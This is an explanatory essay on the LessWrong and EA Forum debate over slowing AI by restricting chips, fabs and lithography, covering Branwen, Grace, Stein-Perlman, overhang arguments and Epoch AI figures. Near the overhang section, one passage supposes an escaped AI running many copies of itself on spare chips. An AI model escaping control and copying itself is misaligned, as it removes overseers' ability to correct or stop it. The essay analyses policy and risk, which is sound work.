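# Chips and fabs as ways to slow AI: the debate on LessWrong and the EA Forum

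## How chips are made, and the first argument for slowing them

LessWrong and the EA (effective altruism) Forum are discussion sites where many readers worry about advanced AI. Since 2012, writers there have argued over whether to slow AI by holding back the computer chips it runs on. They disagree about whether anyone could do this, what the downsides would be, and whether limits on training large models would work better.

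Training an AI model requires a vast number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) on specialised chips, and each use of the model requires further operations. People usually call this computing power "compute". A chip lever is any measure that slows AI by limiting chip research, chip factories, the machines inside those factories or the sale of chips.

### From design to data centre

A chip starts as a design. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a guide to suppliers by the research group Epoch AI, lists Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as the four leading American designers of AI chips. These companies leave the manufacturing to others, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, which by Epoch AI's estimate does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication.

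TSMC's factories, or fabs, build circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit patterns on the wafer. The finer the pattern, the more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) fit on a chip. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the EUV machines.

The piece cut from the wafer is only part of an AI chip. TSMC also does the next step, advanced packaging, which joins that piece to stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The finished chips go into data centres, where developers wire thousands of them together.

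### Four measures, four timetables

"Slowing hardware" can mean several policies, and they take effect at very different speeds.

One target is chip research, the work that makes each new generation of chips faster or cheaper. If it stopped tomorrow, fabs would keep making today's chips at full capacity, and the world's stock of compute would keep growing. Improvements between generations would shrink, but slowly at first, because engineers would still have finished research to put into production.

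Fab capacity is the number of chips the world's fabs can make in a year. A ban on new fabs would leave the existing ones running, so it would start to matter only around the time the banned fabs would have opened, probably years later. An order to halt production would take effect much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes the logic die, the part of an AI chip that does the computing, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Deliveries would therefore stop within roughly four months of a halt at the fab, or two months of a halt in packaging, though chips already in data centres would keep working.

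The effect on AI also depends on which capacity a government limits. In 2025 the four big designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into phones, PCs and networking gear. If a government limited advanced fabs in general, the AI companies could outbid the phone makers for the remaining capacity, at least for a while. Limiting packaging or memory would affect AI almost directly. Epoch AI expects logic to become a tighter constraint over the next few years, though, as AI takes a larger share of it.

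Restrictions on lithography machines affect fabs that have yet to be built or equipped, since machines already installed keep printing. ASML's order book gives a sense of how long the delay would be. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported that the firm had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by a further 30% in 2028. ASML still warned of a shortfall in both years, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026), and Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, described customers eager to secure orders for 2030. A government that blocked new sales today would see most of the effect on chip output towards the end of the decade. There would be little slack to absorb the cut, because buyers already want more machines than ASML can build.

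A training-run cap forbids anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. It takes effect immediately if developers obey it, but it doesn't limit chip production. Fabs keep adding to the supply of chips that developers could use for training as soon as the rule lapsed or someone broke it. Writers in this debate call that potential jump in training compute an overhang.

### Branwen's case

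The debate on chips starts with Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), which he has since updated. Moore's law is the long-standing pattern that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and people also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computing. Branwen argues that the pace of hardware progress affects which kinds of software people can build, including AI; that a few places make the world's chips; that governments have power over those places; and that they could therefore use that power to steer progress.

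He wanted to know how to delay whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in enough detail that a computer could run it as software. The estimates he cites for the computing power this would take run from 10^18 operations per second, if a coarse model of groups of neurons is good enough, to 10^43, if the computer has to simulate single molecules. On the trend of the time, supercomputers would reach the first figure in 2019 and the second in 2111.

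The rival to emulation was AI written from scratch, which might need as much computing power as an emulated brain, or far less if somebody finds algorithms that evolution didn't. Fast hardware therefore favours emulation and mathematical insight favours AI, so slowing hardware makes emulation less likely to arrive first. Slowing both hardware and mathematical progress may only delay both technologies. As a reason to prefer that AI arrive first, Branwen notes that many people thought emulated minds untrustworthy and a danger to humanity's survival, though he calls the question contentious.

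He supports the second claim with many figures. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty firms could make chips at the old 130-nanometre scale, but only five could at 22 or 20 nanometres, because fabs had become so expensive. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and a TSMC plant due to start in 2015 was projected to cost $26 billion, roughly as much as the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars.

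Branwen thought a leading fab might cost more than $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. He was using a rule of thumb that costs double every three or four years, but they have risen more slowly than that. Starting from $5 billion in 2010, even doubling every four years gives about $113 billion by 2028, while an estimate he later added for a TSMC process due that year is a little over $32 billion. Chipmaking still became more concentrated, and to a greater degree than in his figures.

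As for exposure to governments, the leading fabs all stood in the United States or allied countries, and a plant of that size, with its demands for power and water, is very hard to hide. He judged sabotage by non-state groups futile. A government or a coalition could withdraw research subsidies, regulate, or punish, and the body he imagined doing so was something like a world government. It would have two routes:

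1. End the research. Manufacturers could squeeze some further savings out of existing production, but prices would soon level off.
2. End the production. Researchers could go on learning, but without large fabs every chip would come out of a small, hand-made batch, and each advance would make the batches dearer.

Branwen expected the first route to slow progress in chips quickly, and it would. But the amount of compute in the world would keep rising for as long as the fabs ran, and that amount is what matters to people worried about today's AI.

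He argues that sixty years of Moore's law don't prove it unstoppable, because nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had spent those decades subsidising chips, and the chip-making countries had fought no major war on their own soil. He adds that states have given up technologies before, citing Ming China's ocean voyages and Tokugawa Japan's firearms. When a LessWrong reader pointed out that historians dispute how far Japan gave up guns, he replied that even the sceptics agree people hardly used them.

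### Would production just scatter?

Branwen thinks regulating large fabs would work even if it pushed the industry into many small plants, because large fabs make chips much more cheaply. If the difference were slight, the industry would switch to small plants and the regulation would achieve nothing. As manufacturers make more of a product, their costs fall and they get better at making it, a pattern he says researchers have found in some sixty fields. Companies that moved to small plants would therefore make more expensive chips and improve them more slowly, as the regulator intended.

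I find it hard to fault this for the leading edge.

 

The argument is weaker for older chips. By his own count, 20 firms could make them, so rules aimed only at the newest fabs would still leave many suppliers of slower chips.

As evidence that losing factories sets progress back, Branwen cited hard drives, whose price per unit of storage had been halving every year. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit the area where a quarter of the world's hard drives were made. A LessWrong commenter argued that because research had continued, prices should return to their old trend by 2013, once the plants were restored. Branwen predicted that they would not catch up. He assumed that prices would resume halving every year from their new, higher level, so that a dollar would buy about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it actually bought only 33.

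So the setback was worse than even he had predicted, but the floods may not explain all of it. Mergers had cut the industry to three manufacturers, and he concedes that weaker competition may have kept prices up. He answers that every industry has quirks like this, and that outsiders learn which ones matter only after a disruption. That is fair, but it also means no one can infer from the hard-drive case how large the effect on chips would be.

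### What he conceded

Branwen thinks limits on fabs would probably keep the cost of processing power from falling below a certain level, which would hurt makers of cheap embedded processors and buyers in poor countries. Many businesses had also planned on another decade or more of Moore's law. "Poverty kills", he writes, and so does any delay in economic growth. He says that recommending the policy would require a very solid argument that the change in timing was worth these harms, which he calls "a case I cannot make". He assumes that case for the sake of discussion and asks only whether the policy is feasible.

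Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest he was right about who would suffer. If AI companies use an eighth of the supply of advanced logic chips and can outbid everyone else for more, a general shortage would first hurt people buying ordinary electronics.

### Would the chip-making states agree?

When the essay appeared on LessWrong in 2012, one commenter doubted that countries would coordinate on restricting chips, since they had failed to coordinate on carbon emissions. If some countries outlawed better chips, the commenter argued, others would see an opportunity, and if some banned imports, smugglers would supply whoever needed the computing power. The commenter added that the United States couldn't simply pressure Taiwan, which might prefer the protection of China's nuclear arsenal.

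Branwen replied that stopping Moore's law would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which the world had done surprisingly well. Early in the nuclear age, people expected dozens of countries to have the bomb. Sixty-seven years after Hiroshima, he counted eight, and several others had given up their weapons or programmes. A country that defied a chip ban would also face a harder task than one that wants a bomb, which only has to copy an old design. To keep Moore's law going, it would have to repeatedly advance the state of the art without foreign suppliers.

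The commenter replied that he had called the scheme harder politically, not physically. The non-proliferation treaty placed no controls on the weapons of the five powers that already had them. It protected their monopoly, so they had good reason to enforce it. A chip ban would require the leading manufacturers to give up their own advantage, and any country that merely wanted better computers would lose by signing. Branwen countered that a chip-making country keeps little of the benefit, since chips are small, interchangeable and sold everywhere. He also asked how many decades China would need to catch up on its own.

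Branwen and the commenter were mostly answering different questions. Branwen had a good reply to the worry that a lone holdout would carry on as before, but the commenter had the stronger argument on whether the main producers would ever sign, and Branwen comes close to agreeing. He rates China's consent a remote possibility, because its government depends on economic growth, distrusts international agreements and feels entitled to whatever the West allowed itself while it was developing. He also points out that the United States declined to stop the Soviet bomb by force when the danger was far plainer than any danger from AI, and he concludes with near certainty that no country will ever attack fabs to delay AI. His third claim, that the fabs are vulnerable to states, is about what governments could do, and he has little hope that they will do it.

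### How deep learning changed the argument

Anthony Berglas had already proposed a ban on faster chips, for a simpler reason. He argued that a small team of programmers anywhere might write a dangerous AI, but nobody can build an advanced chip in a garage, so outlawing the chips would deprive AI of computing power. Branwen found this proposal only after writing his own essay, and he notes that Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

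In 2012 Berglas wanted to hold back AI, while Branwen reasoned that slower chips would make AI from clever algorithms more likely to arrive before emulation. Then deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, took over the field. Developers found that the networks kept getting better as they used more compute on them. The four big American designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

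AI progress, like progress in emulation, had come to depend on hardware. Branwen's points about the cost and concentration of fabs therefore apply unchanged to AI, and a reader who fears AI can now use them for Berglas's purpose. Better algorithms still let developers get the same capability from less compute, however, and a limit on chips would not stop work on them. Katja Grace's 2022 case for thinking seriously about slowing AI concerned this compute-intensive kind of AI.

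## What Grace and Stein-Perlman said about chips

In 2022, many people who feared advanced AI assumed that trying to slow it was hopeless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), who worked at the research group AI Impacts, accused them of a double standard. They had spent well over a decade on the extremely ambitious project of designing a safe superhuman machine, yet they rejected slowing AI as too ambitious after very little thought. Grace guessed that some efforts to slow AI would be worthwhile, but her main claim was only that people should think about it properly.

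Her essay is long, and very little of it concerns chips. She mentions hardware or compute in four places, two of them in an eleven-item list of what slowing AI might involve. Item 2, persuading people to stop advancing AI, includes hardware manufacturers alongside researchers and funders. Item 8, reducing the compute available for AI, is eighteen words long and lists regulation of production and trade, sellers' choices, buying compute and trade strategy as examples. She doesn't explain how any of these would work, and she gives more space to an idea for changing how journals publish research. The other two mentions are a passing remark about spending on hardware and a footnote that quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky.

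### Which kind of slowing?

Grace counts three things as slowing dangerous AI:

1. AI progress in general becomes slower, as it would if funding fell.
2. People and money move from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes into other work.
3. Researchers halt some categories of work until they can be strongly confident that it is safe.

Chip levers mainly do the first. They may do a little of the second, because expensive compute makes the largest models less attractive than small specialised ones. But expensive compute also rewards anyone who finds a way to get the same capability from less of it, and that work may be just as risky. Chip levers do almost nothing for the third, since a chip maker doesn't know what its customers will train. A regulator who wants to forbid one type of model until it passes certain tests needs rules about training.

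### Do her arguments carry over to chips?

Most of the essay defends slowing AI by any means, so it's worth checking how well that defence works for chips.

Grace argues that people often hold back valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear power, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Useful technologies can also stall when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

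Chips fit this pattern badly. In most of her cases people objected to the technology itself, and hardly anyone objects to a faster processor. Governments do police the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, but those materials have few other buyers, while chips go into almost everything. Fossil fuels may be a closer comparison, and countries keep burning them despite wide agreement about the harm. Chips also don't lack interest, as penicillin did in the 1930s. Nuclear power is her most encouraging example for slowing AI through chips, because it was an established industry with huge, expensive plants. Several countries stopped building new plants but kept running the old ones, which is roughly what a ban on new fabs would do.

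Grace also answers the worry that regulators don't understand AI well enough to slow it. She writes that ignorant regulation slows things down every day, usually by accident, because messing something up takes much less understanding than making it run well. She tentatively expects that broad efforts to slow things around AI would slow AI on net, even if they were badly aimed.

This is probably true of chipmaking, which depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers. But a rule can slow chipmaking without slowing AI much, as a general limit on advanced fabs would at first. A regulator has to know how the industry works to target packaging or memory instead, so discernment matters more here than she suggests.

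Her case for a temporary delay carries over better. Even if huge efforts delayed AI by only a couple of years, Grace thinks this could be well worth having. Safety research and policy work would continue, relations between countries might improve, and the public might change its mind and allow more time, as people changed their minds about Covid in February 2020. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, so people need to spend only a tiny fraction of that time usefully. She also complains that people tend to treat a limited effect as no effect, calling a regulation worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project.

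All of this applies to a delay caused by scarce chips, as long as the delay comes before dangerous AI does. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years would expect little benefit from a ban on selling lithography machines, because it would take effect too slowly, even if an extra year would be valuable.

### Yudkowsky's time limit

The essay's most important passage about hardware is in the footnote, which quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could kill everyone. He says people can't simply decide not to build dangerous AI, because graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He says that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that if all the powerful developers hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and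 software comes to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth".

Grace answers that it isn't obvious the delay would be only a year or two, since regulation or public distaste often delays a technology for much longer. She adds that Yudkowsky assumes the world is full of groups that either want to destroy it or are badly mistaken about the danger, and that this needn't be true.

Her answer is reasonable, but it doesn't address the point about hardware. If Yudkowsky is right that weaker and weaker developers can build dangerous AI as chips and algorithms improve, then restraint by the leading companies won't be enough for long, which is a strong reason to care about chips.

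Yudkowsky thinks that anything short of halting both hardware and algorithmic progress would only delay dangerous AI, but the delay could be long. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computing halves every two years and better algorithms halve the compute a dangerous model needs every year. The cost of building one would then fall a thousandfold in under seven years. If hardware prices stopped falling and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, that would take ten years. In this example, halting hardware progress alone would delay the fall in cost by more than three years but not prevent it.

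### Would countries race?

In a 2012 discussion of Branwen's essay, one reader doubted that the main chip-making countries would ever sign a ban. Grace's general reply to such doubts is that people picture an arms race, in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. She thinks this picture is wrong if what they build might kill everyone.

Her model has two players. Building AI costs one unit. If anyone builds it, there is some chance that everybody loses ten units, meaning everything they have. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes ten units from the other. With a 50% chance of disaster, your expected payoffs are:

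| | The other player abstains | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You abstain | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both safely abstain. By the same arithmetic, this is true when the risk is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, building is better even if the other player abstains, which makes it an ordinary arms race. Above 90%, abstaining is better even if the other player builds. Grace stresses that she made up the payoffs, and she argues only that nobody should assume an arms race without checking.

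Adding chips to the model makes agreement harder. A country that gives up advanced AI can keep the rest of its economy, but a country that gives up advanced chips loses ordinary business too. If that loss came to two units, the risk of disaster would have to exceed 55%, rather than 45%, before it made sense to abstain alongside the other player. The doubter of 2012 was therefore right that a chip ban is a lot to ask of the countries that make chips, since they would need to fear AI more than if the agreement covered only AI.

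Branwen thought China's consent was a remote possibility. Grace suggests that if the United States wants to restrain AI but holds back for fear that China would race ahead, China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would accept. She thinks it may be possible to explain this to the relevant people in China.

### Stein-Perlman's list

Four months later, *Slowing AI: Interventions* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) listed ways to slow AI in more detail, borrowing several entries from Grace. One large branch of the list covers restricting what AI companies need: compute, data, outside research, skilled researchers and AI tools that speed up research. Under compute, Stein-Perlman lists five measures.

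- Track compute, and regulate access to it for large training runs. This doesn't reduce the number of chips, but a regulator would need something like it to enforce a training-run cap.
- Intervene on the supply chain or regulate production. Branwen's whole proposal fits under this entry, and Stein-Perlman doesn't say which part of the supply chain he has in mind.
- Buy compute, so that extra demand raises the price in the short term.
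- Perhaps, use export controls and other regulation of trade. These mostly change which countries get the chips.
- Reduce the money AI companies have to spend, by discouraging investment or by making AI products less profitable through policy.

Buying compute needs no government, which makes it attractive to a private group, but the group would have to outbid some of the richest companies in the world. The extra orders would also give manufacturers a reason to expand, so a few years later there might be more chips than if nobody had tried. Cutting the companies' funding has the opposite effect, since manufacturers that expect fewer orders have less reason to expand.

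Stein-Perlman calls the post underdeveloped and the list poorly organised, and says of the list, "I don't analytically endorse it". He doesn't necessarily endorse the individual measures either, and says he hasn't specified who would carry them out. The post, "Interventions", is the seventh of nine in a sequence, also called *Slowing AI*, which he arranged in order of priority and quality. He describes the last three posts as bad. The inclusion of chip production regulation in the list is therefore no evidence that he favoured it.

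### Side effects of a chip lever

He thinks far more highly of another post in the sequence, "Foundations", which the introduction recommends as by far the best source on what to consider when slowing AI. It mostly lists side effects. Slowing AI can be good in itself but still do harm by changing who leads or how companies behave, and he thinks these effects sometimes matter more than the delay.

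Stein-Perlman warns that the compute used in the largest training runs grows so fast that a small cut would cause only a short delay. At tenfold growth a year, a rate he uses elsewhere as an illustration, a government that halved every company's compute would set them back less than four months. Slowing the growth would cause a longer delay. Compute rises a thousandfold in three years at tenfold annual growth, but takes about four years and four months to do so at fivefold growth. This is a reason to prefer acting on chip research or new fabs, which affect growth for years, to a one-off cut in supply.

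Another of his concerns is multipolarity, his word for having many developers near the frontier with short leads between them. He thinks it's bad, and that it's therefore bad to slow the leading companies more than the others. Two policies that remove the same number of chips from the market could have opposite effects on multipolarity. If chips become expensive, the richest companies can still buy them and the small ones drop out. But if a government caps the number of chips each company can get, the leaders stall while the others catch up.

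Stein-Perlman thinks it would probably be bad to slow Western developers more than Chinese ones. Export controls slow China more, while American regulation slows the United States more. Limits on production fall somewhere in between, depending on where the factories' customers are. A cap on TSMC's output would mainly hurt Western AI companies if China were already cut off from TSMC's best chips and had factories of its own. Someone who shares his view would therefore want any cap to cover Chinese fabs too, which would again require getting China to agree.

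He also wants to slow risky AI in particular, and considers most AI systems much less risky than the few that worry him. Limiting chips seems poorly suited to this, because it affects all kinds of AI, including medical imaging and weather forecasting. But a shortage would most affect the models that need the most chips, and Stein-Perlman suggests that compute-intensive models may be among the riskier kinds. How much this helps depends on how closely risk follows compute, and better algorithms weaken that connection every year.

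### The cost in goodwill

Some people think that campaigning to slow AI would do harm even if the policy were sound. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected such a campaign to fail because everyone likes scientific research, new technology and the jobs and cures that come with them. He also expected it to be "massively counterproductive" because AI researchers would come to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". The blogger Scott Alexander had similarly worried about alienating the safety community's friends at AI companies, because the community needs them to take safety seriously there.

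Stein-Perlman's narrower point in "Foundations" is that some measures, including those that don't specifically target dangerous AI, would make AI companies and researchers like the safety community less. This counts against slowing AI through chips, which is about as untargeted as a measure affecting AI can be.

Grace replies that pushing for caution is cooperative, because it helps AI researchers get what they want. They presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many already consider the danger serious. The median researcher in a survey she cites put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%. Grace also denies that researchers have any moral right to endanger everyone else, so asking them to slow down doesn't betray them. She admits they might retaliate, but says this is a practical worry about being punished and should be described as one. Continuing to call the request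 a betrayal makes matters worse, she argues, just as describing every evening with friends as cheating would upset a partner who otherwise wouldn't mind.

Her other reply is about the word "we". Even if slowing AI were a betrayal, only the safety community could be committing it. Many other people also have a stake in not dying, and voters, officials and foreign governments have no friendship with AI companies to protect.

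Grace wrote these replies about AI researchers and didn't consider chip makers or other chip buyers. Parts of the argument fail when applied to those groups.

Grace claims that caution is cooperative, but her survey covered machine learning researchers, and it gives no reason to think that engineers at TSMC or ASML share their fears. An engineer who prints circuits for phones and cars as well as AI chips may not feel involved in AI at all. The phone makers, hospitals and gamers who buy chips have even better grounds to complain about limits on them. Grace can fairly tell an AI developer that he has no right to gamble with other people's lives, but a hospital that wants a faster scanner isn't gambling with anyone's life. Like everyone else, the hospital would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, and if the danger is as great as she fears, that benefit far outweighs the higher price of a scanner.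 But it could reasonably ask why the government didn't restrict AI developers instead.

The reply about "we" holds up much better. In October 2022, two months before the essay, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing national security. Chip makers who lost business had no particular reason to blame people worried about extinction. Stein-Perlman remarks that safety people in the San Francisco area often assume they must persuade politicians, when officials with technical expertise could do much of the work. The safety community would lose little goodwill over rules that officials write for their own reasons, but that protection disappears once safety advocates become known for requesting the rules.

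People may also associate using chips to slow AI with sabotage. Grace complains that "slowing AI" makes people think of industrial sabotage or terrorism, and a reader who looks up the older writing on chips will find Branwen discussing attacks on fabs, though he thought sabotage by private groups would be futile. Grace wants people to think of duller measures, such as lobbying companies to agree on when to pause. Stein-Perlman left out measures that seemed to him both unpromising and norm-violating.

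How much goodwill a limit on chips would lose depends on whom it hurts. Grace's first reply hardly applies to buyers of ordinary electronics, who would be the first to suffer from a general limit on fabs. It applies better to a limit on packaging or memory, which would mostly affect AI companies. She had those companies' researchers in mind, and many of them share her worry. TSMC and the memory makers would still lose money, and her essay gives them no reason to accept that unless they too come to fear the AI their customers are building.

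## Whether capping training without slowing chips backfires

A government could spare hospitals and phone makers by leaving chips alone and capping training runs instead. Many people who worry about AI think a cap on its own would backfire, for these reasons:

1. A government caps training runs.
2. Chips keep improving and piling up.
3. The cap ends suddenly, or somebody evades it.
4. Developers put the accumulated chips to work on much larger models, and capabilities jump to roughly where they would have been anyway.

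A sudden jump in AI capability would leave safety researchers little time to study each level before the next arrived, and everyone else little time to adapt. People usually bring up this overhang argument to oppose a pause. It is also the strongest reason in the debate for slowing chip production, because developers would then have fewer chips with which to make the jump.

### When would a cap cause a jump?

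Stein-Perlman analyzed the argument in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a post on the AI Impacts blog. He thinks a cap on training leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends or fails suddenly and developers can then largely catch up.

Suppose a company stops increasing the size of its training runs for three years. Once it starts again, it might quickly catch up to where it would have been, or it might progress at its old rate and stay three years behind. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but says he doesn't know where. He suggests asking how good a model developers could have made in 2018 with the compute that later went into GPT-4. If it would have been much worse than GPT-4, then developers lacked more than compute, and a large stock of chips wouldn't let them skip ahead. Practice also matters, since a training run of 10^28 FLOP should go better for a company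 that did one of 10^27 a year earlier.

Better models also lead to further progress by speeding up research, earning revenue, producing useful data and attracting investors and staff. A cap would weaken these effects, so Stein-Perlman considers a full catch-up even less realistic. The effect on research is probably much larger now than when he wrote. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month. But a larger effect on research may not make a jump less likely. Developers would keep their existing research tools during a cap, and if the first models trained after it were much better at research, progress could then exceed its old rate.

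A cap could end because a government lets it expire, a court strikes it down, or politicians alarmed by a rival's progress repeal it. Stein-Perlman thinks a sudden end is plausible but far from inevitable. He advises anyone designing a cap to plan what follows it, for example by raising the ceiling gradually or requiring safety audits of large training runs.

Evasion is harder to plan for. Stein-Perlman points out that monitoring all training runs above a given size gets harder as the world's total compute grows, although monitoring methods may improve. So a growing stock of chips makes a cap more likely to fail and makes the failure worse.

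A delay might be worthwhile even if it ends in a jump. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable near the end, when researchers have powerful models to work with, so he prefers two years of steady progress to two years of none followed by two years' worth at once. But a delay also adds time overall, and he would accept a small overhang to get a moderate delay.

Near the end of the post, he calls it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI creates an overhang, because some ways of slowing it clearly don't, and one of his examples is increasing the cost of compute. When a government lifts a training-run cap, the chips are already in data centres. The effects of a limit on fabs or lithography machines would fade more slowly after repeal, because companies would still have to make the machines, equip the fabs and install the chips. A gigawatt-scale data centre alone takes about two years to build,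 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

An intervention on chips avoids an overhang only if it keeps the chips from being made. Stein-Perlman's list of interventions includes buying compute to push up its price, but a group that did so could later sell everything at once. Lifting export controls could also give one country's developers a sudden supply of chips that already exist.

### How much compute would pile up?

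An illustrative calculation shows how much it matters which method is used to slow chips. According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, so higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.68 (2.5 ÷ 1.49).

Suppose that the world's stock of AI compute also grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, that no chips wear out, and that a training-run cap lasts three years. If today's stock is 1, it was 0.4 a year ago, so the past year's output was 0.6. Without limits on chips, output grows by a factor of 2.5 in each of the next three years, starting with 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 next year. If chip quality is frozen but spending keeps rising, output grows by a factor of only 1.68 a year.

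| Chips during the cap | Output in years 1, 2 and 3 | Stock after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.5, 3.75, 9.38 | 15.6 |
| Quality frozen | 1.01, 1.69, 2.83 | 6.5 |
| Output held at last year's level | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Production stopped | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

Freezing chip quality would prevent more than half of the compute stockpile that would otherwise build up, but developers would still end the cap with over six times today's compute. A real ban on chip research would limit the stockpile less because it would take effect slowly. Over three years, holding chip output steady would limit it much more than freezing quality.

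Chip controls can make an overhang much smaller, but they can't remove it, because the jump in training compute when a cap ends depends on more than the stock of chips. The compute used to train leading language models has been growing fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years, partly because developers have used a growing share of the world's chips and trained for longer. They could therefore exceed the old cap even if chip production had stopped. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In principle, OpenAI could have expanded its compute about sevenfold or more without any new chips by outbidding everyone else.

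A reader of Stein-Perlman's post raised a different worry. He wrote that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight. By those numbers, the chips that trained it could run more than a thousand copies. An AI that escaped to other computers could run more copies of itself if the world had more chips, and a cap on training runs doesn't limit the number of chips. Stein-Perlman is right that a stable cap prevents a jump in training, but even under that cap, fifteen times as many chips could run roughly fifteen times as many copies of the models it allows.

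### Has this happened with other technologies?

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 case studies. He found no good example of a technology that was halted by something external, such as a war or a law, while an important input to it kept improving, and that then quickly returned to its old trend.

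The closest case was the land speed record. It stalled in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and apart from a new record in 1947 made little progress until 1963. Engines improved a lot in the meantime, but private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds then rose very fast for two years, though they didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again.

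Fibre-optic cables fit the pattern on a graph, but the cause was internal to the technology. Engineers needed three changes to work at once before they could make the next generation of cable. American alcohol prohibition looked like a promising example because industry kept improving during the ban. But Heninger couldn't find usable data on production costs, and Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that costs fell suddenly. LessWrong readers also discussed the US Navy between the world wars. The reply was that a navy's tonnage depends mostly on the international situation, and that the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern.

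Heninger's search is a good reason not to assume a jump by default. But it is weaker evidence about AI. A reader of AI Impacts objected that the bottleneck for many technologies is research on the technology itself, whereas for AI it might be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI. The land speed record is the case where a crucial input clearly kept improving for other customers, and it also came closest to catching up.

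Heninger's explanations for the lack of examples are more speculative. He argues that temporary restrictions tend to last because the coalition that won them still exists when they come up for renewal. When they do end, they often leave stricter rules behind. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences imposed a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different sources), and strict guidelines replaced it a year later. A ban also scares off investors and talented people, and the talented people are slow to return. All this makes a sudden, complete repeal less likely, but it doesn't help prevent evasion. If a cap lasts for decades while compute gets cheaper, people have more and more opportunity to break it.

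His last explanation was that racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers didn't care whether anyone was trying to break the land speed record. But AI companies are among the biggest customers for chips, and chip makers would notice if they stopped buying.

### Would a cap slow chips by itself?

A later LessWrong post based its main case on this point, arguing that a pause in large training runs would reduce investment in chip research, factories and data centres, and lead fewer people to enter the field. The author thought developers couldn't make up the lost time quickly because many of these things have to happen in sequence. The author also saw the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence that progress had several bottlenecks and that a pause wouldn't clear them all.

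The author also asked how quickly developers could use up an overhang. If the last stretch before superhuman AI would have taken two years anyway, and using up the overhang also took two years, safety researchers would lose no time with powerful models. The overhang would do much harm only if developers used it up within months, or perhaps a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* somewhat supports the idea that this would be slow, with a best guess that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. But much of that time presumably goes into building new compute, and after a cap much of the compute would already be running.

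One commenter answered with a calculation for a three-year pause. Nvidia would release three new generations of chips, each four times better, so a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64. Developers would also be willing to double their spending each year, for a factor of eight. Multiplied, these factors would make the first training run after the pause effectively about 32,000 times larger.

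The estimate for chips was much too high. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the improvement since 2023 at 49% a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66%. Over three years, that is a factor of about 3.3 rather than the commenter's 64. Correcting only that guess lowers the total to about 1,700. That's still a very big jump, but most of it now comes from the guess about algorithms, which limits on chips wouldn't directly affect.

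The author complained that the commenter had ignored how investment responds to demand. The commenter replied that Nvidia also sells graphics cards to gamers, and that people would keep buying chips to run existing models. The commenter was largely right about this. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of that went to serving customers. But investors are also paying for what they expect future models to do, so a cap that lowered those expectations could sharply reduce spending on AI chips and data centres, which is approaching $1 trillion a year.

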